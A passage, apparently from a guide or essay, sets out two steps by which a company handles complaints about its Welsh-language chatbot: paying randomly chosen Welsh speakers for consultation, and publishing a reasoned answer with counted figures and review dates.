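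4. Consult the people affected. The company invites Welsh speakers chosen at random, including some who have stopped using the chatbot, and pays them for their time. It also asks Welsh-language organisations to suggest people who would never have complained online. Participants discuss the problem with one another and can change the questions. They may care less about the switch to English than about a local council that has replaced its Welsh-speaking staff with the chatbot. Engineers can't fix that, but the company can decide whether to go on selling the chatbot for that purpose.

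5. Publish a reasoned answer. The company explains what it found, how it measured the problem, what it will change and which requests it has refused, and sends this to everyone who reported the fault. It gives the reasons for each refusal and a date for looking at the decision again. Any percentage comes with the number of people behind it and a clear statement of who was counted. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, for example, it could have published the share of paying users who still chose the model.
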